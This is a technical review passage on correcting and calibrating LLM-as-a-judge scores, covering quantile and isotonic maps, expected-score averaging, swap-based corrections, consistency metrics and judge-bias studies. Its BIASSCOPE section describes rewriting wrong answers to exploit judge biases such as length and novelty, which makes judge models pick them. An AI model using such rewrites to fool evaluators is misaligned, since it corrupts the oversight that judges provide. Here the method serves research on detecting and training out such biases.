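| Judge's score | Human scores for those answers | Judge scores at or below | Linear | Isotonic | Quantile matching |
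|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2 | 20% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 60% | 2.4 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 5 | 90% | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 100% | 4.4 | 4 | 5 |

The person gave two 1s, four 2s, three 4s and one 5, so 60% of the human scores are at or below 2. The judge's 3 is also at the 60% mark, so quantile matching turns it into a 2. In the same way, a 2 becomes a 1, while 4 and 5 stay the same.

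Isotonic regression compresses the scores into the range from 1.5 to 4, although the person used the whole scale. Linear correction also narrows the range. Both methods estimate the average human score for each judge score, and averages vary less than individual scores. With linear correction, the fraction of the human spread that remains equals the correlation between judge and person, which is 0.65 here, so the corrected scores have 65% of the human spread. Similar compression occurred after isotonic regression in a 2026 study of inpatient diagnosis.

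Quantile matching reproduces the human distribution exactly in this example, but it can move individual scores the wrong way or leave them wrong. The judge's only 5 stays a 5, although the person gave that answer a 4. The formula always turns the judge's highest score into the highest human score in the anchor set, even if the judge gives its highest score far more often than people do.

### How well the corrections work, and how many anchors they need

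*Quantiles, Not Points* compares 17 corrections on four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, and five datasets with five-point scales. Its own method, streaming quantile matching, keeps running counts of judge and human scores and updates the map from one to the other after every new label. The table shows medians on held-out answers. The distance between distributions is the average number of points scores would have to move to turn one into the other.

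| Correction | Average error, points | Distance between distributions | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.77 | about 0.36 | about 42% |
| Linear | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |

All three corrections made individual scores more accurate by similar amounts. They differed mainly in the shape of the score distribution, where isotonic regression did worse than no correction. The figures for methods that update as labels arrive appear to come from whichever stage did best on the test answers, which would give those methods an unfair advantage over isotonic regression, which was fitted only once. But linear correction was also updated label by label, and it did no better than the raw judge on shape.

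More anchors brought little improvement. For methods fitted in one go, using the whole pool instead of a tenth of it reduced average error by only 4.3%. For methods that update step by step, stopping after 200 labels gave about the same error as using the whole pool, and stopping after 100 was about 2% worse.

The type of task mattered more. No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every question has its own rubric. A correction depends on a 4 from the judge meaning roughly the same thing each time, which is less likely when the criteria change with every question.

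Correction also brought the average error of a smaller judge, GPT-OSS-20B, to within 0.02 points of GPT-5's, shrinking the gap by 84%. Four even smaller judges gained less, and one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, fell further behind.

In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (May 2026), Morandi examines when a linear correction is no longer enough. The linear corrector is Bayesian. It starts from a loose expectation that the judge's scores are about right, with intercept α near 0 and slope β near 1, and updates this as anchors arrive to give a range of plausible slopes. A slope below 0.3 means the judge's scores barely follow human scores on that rubric, so if β may well be that low, Morandi advises examining the prompt instead of correcting further.

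The alternative is a neural flow, in which a small network assigns a speed and direction to every point on the scale. Each raw score moves along the scale at those speeds for a fixed time to reach its corrected value, so the correction can follow almost any smooth curve. Morandi fitted both correctors to 100 and then 1,500 anchors and tested them on 200 other items.

| Corrector | Anchors | Average error, points | Pearson correlation | KL divergence from reference scores |
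|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Bayesian linear | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Bayesian linear | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Neural flow | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Neural flow | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

Morandi concludes that the linear corrector suits about 100 anchors and the flow suits 1,000 or more. The evidence for switching methods as anchors increase is thin. The flow already had the lower average error with 100 anchors. The linear corrector was ahead only on the shape of the distribution, in a single random draw of the data. Over 50 draws, its divergence with 100 anchors averaged 0.060, slightly worse than the flow's 0.058, which Morandi measured on only one draw.

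The judge in this experiment is also artificial. Morandi used GPT-4's ratings in place of human ones and generated the judge's scores from them with a formula. The formula includes a bend that a straight line can't fit, so the flow's advantage may be smaller on a real judge. The 50 draws do show clearly that the linear corrector barely improved beyond 100 anchors, since its average error was 0.387 with 100 and 0.384 with 1,500.

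### What an increasing map cannot change

A correction can bring a judge's scores much closer to human scores without making the judge any better at telling good answers from bad ones. If the map g is strictly increasing, then for any two answers x and y

$$S_x > S_y \iff g(S_x) > g(S_y)$$

Correcting the scores doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so any conflict with the judge's direct comparisons remains. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction. The neural flow has the same limit, apart from a little noise in its computation, because a flow along a one-dimensional scale can't change the order of two scores. Its Pearson correlation rose because that measure depends on how closely the relationship follows a straight line, as well as on the order.

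Isotonic regression and quantile matching can also merge neighbouring scores. In the table of ten answers, suppose the judge's only 5 had a human score of 3 instead of 4. The average human score would then be lower for the judge's 5 than for its 4s, so isotonic regression would pool them and give all four answers 3.5. Merging two ratings resolves a conflict with a comparison of the two answers only if the comparison was a tie. If the comparison had picked the higher-rated answer, merging the ratings would create a conflict.

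An increasing map can change how systems rank, however, because their average scores depend on the distances between scores. Suppose one chatbot gets a 3 on all five of its answers, while another gets two 4s and three 2s. The first leads, 3.0 to 2.8. After the quantile matching in the table, the second leads, 2.2 to 2.0.

Temperature scaling has a similar limit for comparisons, because it never moves a probability across 0.5. Suppose a judge assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9 when the answers are shown in one order and 0.4 in the other. Halving its internal scores changes these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.45, so the judge is less confident but still prefers a different answer in each order.

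A correction can remove contradictions only if it uses more information than a single score or probability from one prompt, or if it moves the point at which the verdict changes.

### Several scores from one judgment

*SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference, collects several scores from the judge in one call. The basic prompt covers helpfulness, accuracy, coherence, fluency, safety and engagement, and also requests an overall score. A small conventional model, such as a random forest, then learns from human labels how to combine these scores.

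This can change a ranking. Suppose two summaries both get an overall 4, but one has a 5 for accuracy and a 3 for fluency, while the other has a 3 for accuracy and a 5 for fluency. If the people who labelled the anchors cared more about accuracy, the small model can learn to rank the first summary higher. The table compares this method with correcting a single score. AUC measures how well a judge's confidence separates the two possible labels, with 0.5 equal to chance.

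| Test | Measure | Uncorrected | One score corrected | SAJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, summaries | Rank correlation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| SummEval, summaries | Typical error, points | 1.46 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| MT-Bench, pairs of answers | Accuracy | 78% | 78% | 86% |
| MT-Bench, pairs of answers | AUC | – | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| LLM-Rubric, good or bad | Accuracy | 65% | 67% | 61% |

On SummEval, correcting one score cut the typical error by almost two-thirds and left the rank correlation at 0.60, as expected for an increasing map. SAJA improved both, but much of its gain in rank correlation came from the wording of the rubric. The correlation was 0.66 with broad criteria and 0.74 with more specific ones. On LLM-Rubric, a set of conversations between people and AI systems, SAJA had lower accuracy than the uncorrected judge but a higher F1.

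Kola and colleagues write that 100 to 500 labels are typically enough. On SummEval, a fifth of the labels, or around 250 to 320, gave a Pearson correlation of 0.78, close to the 0.81 with all of them. On MT-Bench, a fifth of the labels, or more than 400 pairs, gave an AUC of only 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The small model has to combine 14 scores in the pairwise task, seven for each answer, which may explain why it needs more data.

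In the reported SummEval results, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with SAJA had a rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4.1 without it. Qwen scored 0.62 without SAJA, so the correction accounts for most of the gap, but GPT-4.1 wasn't a stronger starting point on this test.

*Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026) uses regression models to correct a judge's scores. The models take the judge's written rationale as input along with its score, so two answers with the same original score can receive different corrected scores.

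### The average of the judge's scores instead of the most likely one

A frozen judge can output its expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, instead of its most likely score, as a judge trained with RAFT or TRACT does. This requires no labels. Two answers that would both get a written "4" might then get 4.4 and 3.6, and answers with different written scores can switch order.

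*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the average score with the most likely score for four judges on two benchmarks, across ratings and comparisons. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When Llama-3.1-8B rated answers one at a time on a nine-point scale without written reasoning, using the average raised its accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 72.2% to 79.3%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.0%.

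Breaking ties accounts for nearly all of the gain. Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and on those pairs the average score favored the right answer 69% of the time. Since a tie already counts as half right, breaking these ties would add about 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 3.7 of 4.0 points. The judges' probabilities therefore contained information about which of two equally rated answers was better.

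The method also helps judges after supervised training. Prometheus-2-7B, the judge with merged weights, rose from 66.0% to 75.2% on RewardBench when it rated answers without reasoning, but gained only 0.3 points when it reasoned first. Writing an explanation first usually commits the judge to one score, which leaves little variation to average. Reasoning cut the spread of GPT-4o's score distribution by more than half.

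### TrustJudge

Wang and colleagues use the same idea in *TrustJudge* to make ratings and comparisons agree more often. Their judge rates an answer on a 100-point scale instead of a five-point one. The method rescales the probabilities of the possible scores so that they add up to 1, takes the average, and converts it back to the original scale. The conflict ratio fell for every judge in the main test:

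| Judge | Ordinary ratings | Simple probability sum | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

The middle column uses an older method, G-Eval, which also weights each score by its probability but doesn't rescale the probabilities first. G-Eval accounts for most of the improvement, including 7.6 points of the 8.4-point reduction for Llama-3.1-70B. Part of the drop also comes from how the measure treats tied ratings, since averages rarely tie. Llama-3.1-70B still gave contradictory judgments on about one pair in seven, and GPT-4o on more than one in five.

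For comparisons, Wang and colleagues run the judge in both orders and add up the probabilities for each outcome. The judge in the earlier example gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, with no ties allowed, so the right answer wins by 1.3 to 0.7. The combined verdict can't depend on the order because each total includes both orders. The ordinary procedure would record a tie, ignoring that one verdict had a much higher probability than the other.

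On sets of four answers, this cut the non-transitivity ratio from 7.23% to 1.94% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 11.70% to 2.83% for GPT-4o. Most of the earlier violations involved ties, so a method that produces fewer ties would lower the ratio even if it picked winners at random. But the verdicts also matched the reference labels more often, by 1.2 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 6.9 for Llama-3.2-3B. A tie counts as wrong when the reference label has a winner, so some of this gain would also come from any method that picks a winner.

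The combined verdict still requires running the judge twice, and the method doesn't make a poor judge consistent. TrustJudge only reduced the conflict ratio of the Llama model tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning from 58.75% to 49.28%.

Averaging also needs token probabilities, which some closed models don't provide. Kola and colleagues tested how much detail is necessary by giving their small model simplified versions of a judge's probabilities. The small model's scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.37 when it received the full distribution, 0.36 when it received only the two most likely labels, and 0.28 when it received only the most likely one. They suggest asking the judge to write down its best and second-best labels. In the experiment, however, those two labels came from the probabilities, and a judge may give a different second-best label when asked.

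### Corrections learned from swapped prompts

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CalibraEval*, use a judge's own contradictions to fit a correction, so they need no human labels. They show each pair in three ways and record the probability of the label "A" each time. In the first prompt, answer 1 has the label A and comes first. In the second, the answers change places but keep their labels. In the third, the labels change hands, so that A now refers to answer 2. With p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the three probabilities, they look for the increasing map g that minimizes the sum over all pairs of

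$$[g(p_0) + g(p_2) - 1]^2 + [g(p_0) - g(p_1)]^2 - \lambda\,[g(p_0) - g(p_2)]^2$$

The first term is zero when the judge's preference for an answer stays the same after the answer's label changes. The second is zero when position alone makes no difference. The third rewards the map for keeping the two answers' probabilities apart, because a map that turned every probability into 0.5 would also make the first two terms zero.

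Like the maps for ratings, this map is increasing, but it can change a verdict because it doesn't have to map 0.5 to itself. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when answer 1 is labeled A, and 0.6 when answer 2 is labeled A. It picks A both times, so it contradicts itself about which answer is better. A map that sends 0.9 to 0.65 and 0.6 to 0.35 makes answer 1 the winner both times. In effect, the map raises the probability needed for an "A" verdict well above 0.5.

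A single map for all pairs can only correct a general lean towards one label. If the judge scores A at 0.98 and 0.92 on another pair, the map changes both values to at least 0.65, and the contradiction remains. Random flips in opposite directions also remain, because no single threshold can fix them all.

Li, Chen and colleagues measured agreement across the swapped prompts with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several sets of ratings. Correcting the scores raised average kappa over three benchmarks from 0.31 to 0.39 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.41 to 0.46 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o, which was already much more consistent, rose only from 0.781 to 0.785. Accuracy also improved for the three judges in the main accuracy comparison, with GPT-3.5 rising from 65.3% to 67.1% on RewardBench. Telling the judges to ignore position and length was less dependable and lowered average agreement for five of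 the six judges.

### Corrections learned from other judges

Another label-free target is the average judgment of a group of judges. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge one another's answers and turned each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess. After each comparison, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected.

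This method leaves the judges unchanged and corrects the rating updates that follow their verdicts. A small network compares the two answers with each other and with the answer the judge itself would have written. Many judges favour text that resembles their own, and the network can learn to discount those wins. It sets how far the ratings move, and can replace a clear win with a less extreme probability. Training the network pulls each judge's ratings towards the average over all ten judges. Because the correction depends on the text of the answers, it can treat two identical verdicts differently and change the order of the models.

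The researchers trained the network on one set of prompts and tested it on 100 others with human labels:

| Method | Spread between judges, rating points | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo | 194 | 0.651 |
| UDA | 71 | 0.812 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.510 |
| Average of all ten judges | – | 0.89 |

Without the judge's own answer, the network made the judges agree slightly more with each other but moved them further from human judgments than they were before any correction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this a "false consensus". They also acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the average of their scores will have it too.

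The simple average of the ten judges came closest to the human ratings, and it needs no network. UDA is therefore most useful to a developer who can train the network once with many judges and then wants to run only one. All these correlations are imprecise because they compare ratings of only ten models.

### Correction and fine-tuning compared

Few of these studies compare a corrected judge with a retrained one. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), by Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, does so for emotion labels. Isotonic regression was the correction that came closest to the distribution of human labels, but the corrected models still did worse than a fine-tuned one. *Quantiles, Not Points* notes the isotonic regression finding, which is the opposite of its own result for ratings.

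Correcting scores may be the best option for a developer with a few hundred labels, a fixed rubric and a closed judge. A developer with access to the weights can also retrain the judge and then correct its scores, since using the average score improved Prometheus-2-7B after its supervised training, and a new map can be fitted to any retrained judge.

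## Does a more consistent judge judge better?

Most of these methods make a judge contradict itself less often, but researchers disagree about whether they also make it more accurate. J4R treats a change of verdict after the answers are swapped as a sign that the judge is guessing. If so, a judge that stops changing its verdicts has stopped guessing and should be more accurate. But a judge can be perfectly consistent without judging well, for example by always preferring the longer answer or, as Zarei and colleagues point out, by calling every pair a tie.

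### Accuracy brings consistency

More consistent judges are usually more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark of how well judges recognise answers that follow instructions, and found a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate. In *Reliability without Validity*, the median flip rate of 16 judges rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench. But the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped less often there than on MT-Bench.

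Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic. A judge is wrong in one order on every pair it flips, so a judge that is right 95% of the time can flip on at most 10% of pairs. But a judge that never flips could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%. The correlation therefore doesn't show that making a particular judge more consistent would make it more accurate.

Many errors also look systematic. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* had several copies of the same judge vote on each LLMBar pair. One copy of Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority vote of five was right 48.2%. The copies mostly made the same mistakes, with an error correlation of at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges.

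### How often consistent verdicts are right

The published results for J4R and J1 allow a more direct test. If a judge can't answer "tie", subtracting its consistent accuracy from its order consistency gives the share of pairs it gets wrong in both orders. Dividing consistent accuracy by order consistency gives the share of its consistent verdicts that are right. Neither paper reports these two figures, but both can be calculated from their tables.

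| Judge and benchmark | Training | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Consistent verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J4R, JudgeBench | Before | 49.1% | 19.7% | 71.4% |
| J4R, JudgeBench | After | 56.9% | 24.3% | 70.1% |
| J4R, ReasoningJudgeBench | Before | 37.7% | 30.9% | 55.0% |
| J4R, ReasoningJudgeBench | After | 45.0% | 35.5% | 55.9% |
| J1 8B, PPE Correctness | Both orders | 39.1% | 24.1% | 61.9% |
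| J1 8B, PPE Correctness | Joint reward | 43.9% | 27.4% | 61.6% |
| J1 8B, JudgeBench | Both orders | 42.0% | 30.3% | 58.1% |
| J1 8B, JudgeBench | Joint reward | 45.4% | 28.6% | 61.4% |

Training made the judges more consistent, but each verdict was about as reliable as before. In three of the four comparisons, the judge got a larger share of pairs wrong in both orders after training. The exception is J1 on JudgeBench, where the difference is about six pairs out of 350.

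The J1 figures are slightly uncertain because the published columns for the judge trained on both orders don't quite agree. Recalculating from its accuracy in each order gives 64.5% on PPE Correctness and 60.4% on JudgeBench, instead of 61.9% and 58.1%. With the recalculated figures, the joint reward made consistent verdicts slightly less reliable on PPE Correctness and slightly more reliable on JudgeBench.

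Consistent accuracy can rise even if a judge learns nothing about which answers are better. The judge in the earlier example is right in both orders on 50 of 100 pairs and flips on 30. Suppose it instead picked a winner for each of those 30 pairs by coin toss and kept that pick in both orders. It would get about 15 of them right, so its consistent accuracy would rise from 50% to about 65%, while its accuracy averaged over the two orders would stay at about 65%.

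Something similar seems to have happened with EvalPlanner, a DPO-trained judge that Whitehouse and colleagues compare with J1. On PPE Correctness, the 8-billion-parameter version flipped far less often than the same-size Llama model without judge training, and its consistent accuracy was 7.1 points higher. But its accuracy averaged over both orders was 52.7%, slightly below Llama's 54.4%.

### The newly settled pairs

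Comparing the reliability of a judge's consistent verdicts before and after training may understate the benefit of consistency training, because the pairs on which a judge changes its verdict are probably harder. If the judge becomes consistent on many of these pairs and its consistent verdicts are as reliable overall as before, it may have improved on the harder pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs should be compared with 50%, the accuracy of a judge that picks one answer at random and sticks to it.

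By that standard, J4R improved. After training, it gave consistent verdicts on 43 more JudgeBench pairs, with 27 more right and 16 more wrong. On ReasoningJudgeBench, it gave consistent verdicts on 177 more pairs, with 109 more right and 68 more wrong. About 62% of the additional consistent verdicts were right on each benchmark. These are net changes, and the published totals don't show how many pairs moved in the opposite direction.

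Averaged over both orders, J4R's accuracy rose only slightly, from 64.7% to 66.3% on JudgeBench and from 53.4% to 54.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench. Training with ordinary GRPO on the same pairs in both orders also made the judge much more consistent, but its average accuracy fell to 62.9% on JudgeBench and 53.0% on ReasoningJudgeBench. Similar gains in consistency can therefore come with either higher or lower accuracy. J4R's link between the orders seems to have helped accuracy, although each figure comes from a single training run.

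Using a larger model made much more difference to how often consistent verdicts were right. Among J1 judges trained on both orders without the joint reward, the 8-billion-parameter judge got 61.9% of its consistent verdicts right on PPE Correctness, compared with 78.4% for the 70-billion-parameter judge. On JudgeBench, they got 58.1% and 75.6% right.

Answer order can't affect Pointwise-J1, but it still made many errors. The 8-billion-parameter version ranked the wrong answer higher on 36.8% of PPE Correctness pairs. When it gave the two answers different scores, it was right 59.4% of the time, no better than the pairwise judge on its consistent verdicts.

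### Sage: testing judges without labels

If consistency tracks accuracy closely enough, developers could choose judges without any human labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025) proposes this with Sage, a test of 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, and it may call a tie. Let y_ij be 1 if the judge prefers answer i when i comes first, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. Sage's two measures are

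$$\text{IPI} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}[\,y_{ij} \ne -y_{ji}\,], \qquad \text{TOV} = \min_{O}\sum_{i \ne j}\mathbf{1}[\,y_{ij} \ne p_{ij}\,]$$

Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the pair's order is swapped. Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking. The minimum is over all rankings O, including those with ties, and p_ij is the verdict that O implies.

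The six answers come from models of very different ability on the easy half of Sage, but all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash on the hard half. The table shows some of the 13 general models tested, all now superseded. Lower values are better.

| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.126 | 0.388 | 6.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 6.70 |
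| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 8.87 |

Across the 13 models, the two measures had rank correlations of about 0.80 and 0.79 with error rates on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially appealing. For RewardBench 2, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.88. These are high enough to roughly rank very different models, but the measures are less reliable for choosing between similar judges, and it is doubtful that Qwen3-4B was really a better judge than GPT-5-Chat.

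IPI and TOV mostly measure the same thing. If the two verdicts on a pair conflict, no ranking can agree with both, so each conflicting pair adds at least 1 to TOV. Gemini 2.5 Pro's IPI of 0.250 on the hard questions means that an average of 3.75 of the 15 pairs conflict, which leaves only about 0.33 of its TOV for other contradictions, such as cycles.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* argues that TOV can substitute for accuracy because it sets a minimum number of errors. If the correct verdicts form a ranking, Llama-3.1-8B must have been wrong on at least 8.87 of 30 hard verdicts on average, or about 30%. But the true number could be higher, because a judge that always preferred the longer answer, or always called a tie, would score a perfect 0 on both measures.

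The ranking of judges also depends on which kind of consistency is measured. On the hard questions, GPT-5-Chat's ratings agreed with its comparisons on 41.5% of pairs, the highest of the 13 judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge by IPI, came eighth with 32.5%. Llama-3.1-8B had the worst IPI but came third.

Sage also tests judges fine-tuned to grade, and five of the six were more consistent than their base models. On the hard questions, Mistral-7B had an IPI of 0.765, and Prometheus 2, which was fine-tuned from it, had an IPI of 0.592. But when Xu and colleagues ran Prometheus 2 on JudgeBench, it was right in both orders on only 24.9% of pairs, about the same as random guessing.

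### Errors that swapping can't reveal

A judge can be very consistent and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B gave the most consistent verdicts of all the judges across repeated runs of the same prompt, with a reliability of 0.992. It also had the strongest position bias and one of the lowest agreements with the correct labels on JudgeBench (a kappa of 0.289). Repeating a prompt can't reveal position bias, because the bias favors the same slot every time.

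Swapping the answers does reveal position bias, but it misses any bias that depends on what the answers contain. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, search for such biases automatically. The method starts with a library of seven known biases and repeats these steps for up to four rounds:

1. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to appeal to a known bias, while trying to keep the answer wrong.
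2. The judge compares the pairs. When it picks the wrong answer, it has to explain its mistaken reasoning in more depth.
3. The stronger model reads these explanations, names the biases behind them and merges duplicates.
4. It then rewrites the worse answers in JudgeBench to appeal to each new bias. If the judge makes more errors than on the original pairs, the bias joins the library.

Biases found this way include preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that match the source text exactly. The method found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges. Their error rate on JudgeBench rose by an average of 6.9 points, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 41.7% to 52.5%.

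The reported number of biases is probably too high. Any increase in errors is enough to confirm a bias, so some harmless rewrites will be counted as biases by chance. Lai and colleagues also measure the average increase in errors on the same pairs they used to select the biases, which tends to exaggerate the increase.

Length may also explain more of the effect than they suggest. On RewardBench, rewriting the worse answers raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When they cut the rewritten answers back to roughly the original length, the error rate was 27.9%. Cutting the text may have removed some of the other appeals too, so we can't fully separate their effect from that of length.

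Length alone had an even larger effect. When the worse answers grew from an average of 183 tokens to 375, Llama's error rate reached 58.5%. Judges that prefer longer answers therefore do exist, at least among small models from 2024. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no correlation between length and verdicts for any of its 21 judges, but it didn't lengthen bad answers to mislead the judges.

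Lai and colleagues then built JudgeBench-Pro, a benchmark of errors that a swap test would miss. They made 6,200 biased versions of JudgeBench pairs and kept the 1,341 for which Qwen3-32B chose the same wrong response in both orders. Human checks reduced the set to 1,178.

Other models made many of the same mistakes. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of the pairs. A judge that guessed or always picked the answer in the same position would be wrong on about half. If GPT-4o's error rate is about the same in both orders, then on at least 49% of the pairs it must pick the wrong answer whichever one comes first. Doubao-Seed-1.6 was wrong on only 20.4%, so these errors aren't universal.

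Training can reduce errors of this kind if the data target them. DPO on an ordinary preference dataset raised Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on RewardBench from 21.5% to 23.2%. When Lai and colleagues rewrote the rejected answers in that dataset to appeal to the biases, DPO instead lowered the error rate from 21.5% to 20.3%. The improvement is small, but it comes from teaching the judge to ignore those biases, which rewarding it for giving the same verdict in both answer orders wouldn't do.

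Sometimes an unchanged verdict is itself the error. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) includes a test that puts a flaw into an answer, so that a good judge should change its verdict. Some verdicts also change by chance, so the test corrects for that. If a judge misses a share b of the flaws and gives the same verdict on repeated identical prompts at a rate CR, its verdict stays unchanged at a rate RR, where

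$$RR + CR - 1 = b\,(2\,CR - 1)$$

For example, if a judge repeats its verdict 95% of the time and keeps the same verdict on 23% of flawed answers, it misses 20% of the flaws. A developer who counted every unchanged verdict as a success would reward the judge for missing those flaws.

### Accuracy where people disagree

JudgeBench and PPE Correctness have checkable answers. It is less clear what an accurate verdict would be when people disagree about which answer is better. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Beyond correlation* using MNLI, a dataset in which five people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They had Claude 3 Sonnet label each item 20 times and compared its most common label with the human majority. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for one part of the dataset.

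| Items | Between people | Between the judge's own runs | Judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four agreed | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.37 |

Across all items, the judge seems to match people about as well as they match each other. But on the items where all five people agreed, the judge gave a different label 11% of the time, even though its own runs still agreed almost perfectly with each other. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that language models make systematic, reproducible errors, while standard measures of agreement assume the random errors that people tend to make.

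Comparing the judge with the human agreement of 1.00 is slightly unfair, because the items were selected so that all five people agreed on them. A sixth person would probably disagree on some.

On the disputed items, the judge agreed with the majority more than people agreed with each other, but even a random labeller can appear to do that. When two people give different labels, a third labeller matches one of them or neither, so can't agree with them less than they agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement.

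For matters of taste, they also compare the full spread of labels. They group items by the most common human label, or by the median for ratings, and calculate

$$JS_b = \sum_{r} \frac{|B_r|}{n}\, JS\!\left(P_r^{\text{human}} \,\|\, P_r^{\text{judge}}\right)$$

Here B_r is the group of items with human label r, n is the total number of items, and P_r is the distribution of labels in that group. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If people choose A 70% of the time in a group and the judge always chooses A, the divergence is about 0.17. If the judge also chooses A 70% of the time, the divergence is 0, even if the judge picks B on the wrong items.

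Consistency is less valuable when people disagree about which answer is better. If they split evenly between two answers, a judge that always picks the same one agrees with a randomly chosen person no more often than one that switches between them.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would take one judge after supervised training and continue its training in three ways, using the same pairs and the same number of updates. One version would earn rewards for correct verdicts, with each order scored separately. Another would earn rewards that depend on its verdicts in both orders together. A third would earn rewards only for agreeing with itself, without any labels. Each version would need several training runs.

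Researchers would use test pairs with definite answers and record every verdict before and after training. The most informative pairs would be those on which the original judge flipped. If training only makes the judge's verdicts consistent, it should be right on about half of the pairs it no longer flips on. Around 260 of those pairs would be enough to distinguish a true accuracy of 60% from 50% about nine times in ten. Anyone with J4R's individual verdicts could already make this comparison.

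The comparison should also include the original judge with its flips settled by adding up its probabilities from the two orders, as TrustJudge does. If the version trained with linked rewards doesn't beat this combined verdict, its training has saved a second run without improving the judge's choices. A separate set of pairs like those in JudgeBench-Pro, with new biases, would show whether training corrects or adds to the errors that the judge makes in both orders.

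## Does calibration last when models and tasks change?

Researchers who train a judge expect its consistency to carry over to new material. Xu and colleagues, for example, designed J4R's training to teach the judge that the order of two answers doesn't matter, which should hold for any pair. Those who instead correct a frozen judge's scores plan to refit the correction whenever the judge or the material changes, because a map from judge scores to human scores describes one judge on one kind of material.

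### Answers from newer models

Singh and colleagues tested trained judges on answers from newer models. They sorted nine open-weight models into two groups by how often each solved olympiad-style mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset on a single try. The older, weaker group solved 17% to 26%, and the newer, stronger group 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't pick the right answer by recognising a model's style.

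They trained three judges on 70,000 pairs from one group or the other, using SFT, DPO or both losses together. The training text was GPT-4o's judgments. They then tested the judges on about 2,500 pairs with questions the judges hadn't seen. The table shows consistent accuracy averaged over the three judges. The "old judge" was trained on older models' answers and the "new judge" on newer models' answers.

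| Training | Old judge, older answers | Old judge, newer answers | New judge, older answers | New judge, newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 31.6% | – | – |
| SFT | 46.5% | 43.5% | 44.2% | 44.6% |
| DPO | 54.8% | 51.4% | 54.4% | 56.6% |
| SFT and DPO | 62.2% | 57.9% | 61.6% | 63.8% |

Judges trained on older answers kept most of what they had learned when they judged newer ones. They all did worse on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, and Singh and colleagues conclude that trained judges aren't future-proof. But the untrained models also did worse, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, so the newer answers are harder to judge even without training. The average drop was 3.6 points for the trained judges and 3.5 for the untrained models. Training on older answers with both loss functions added 27.1 points on older answers and 26.3 on newer ones.

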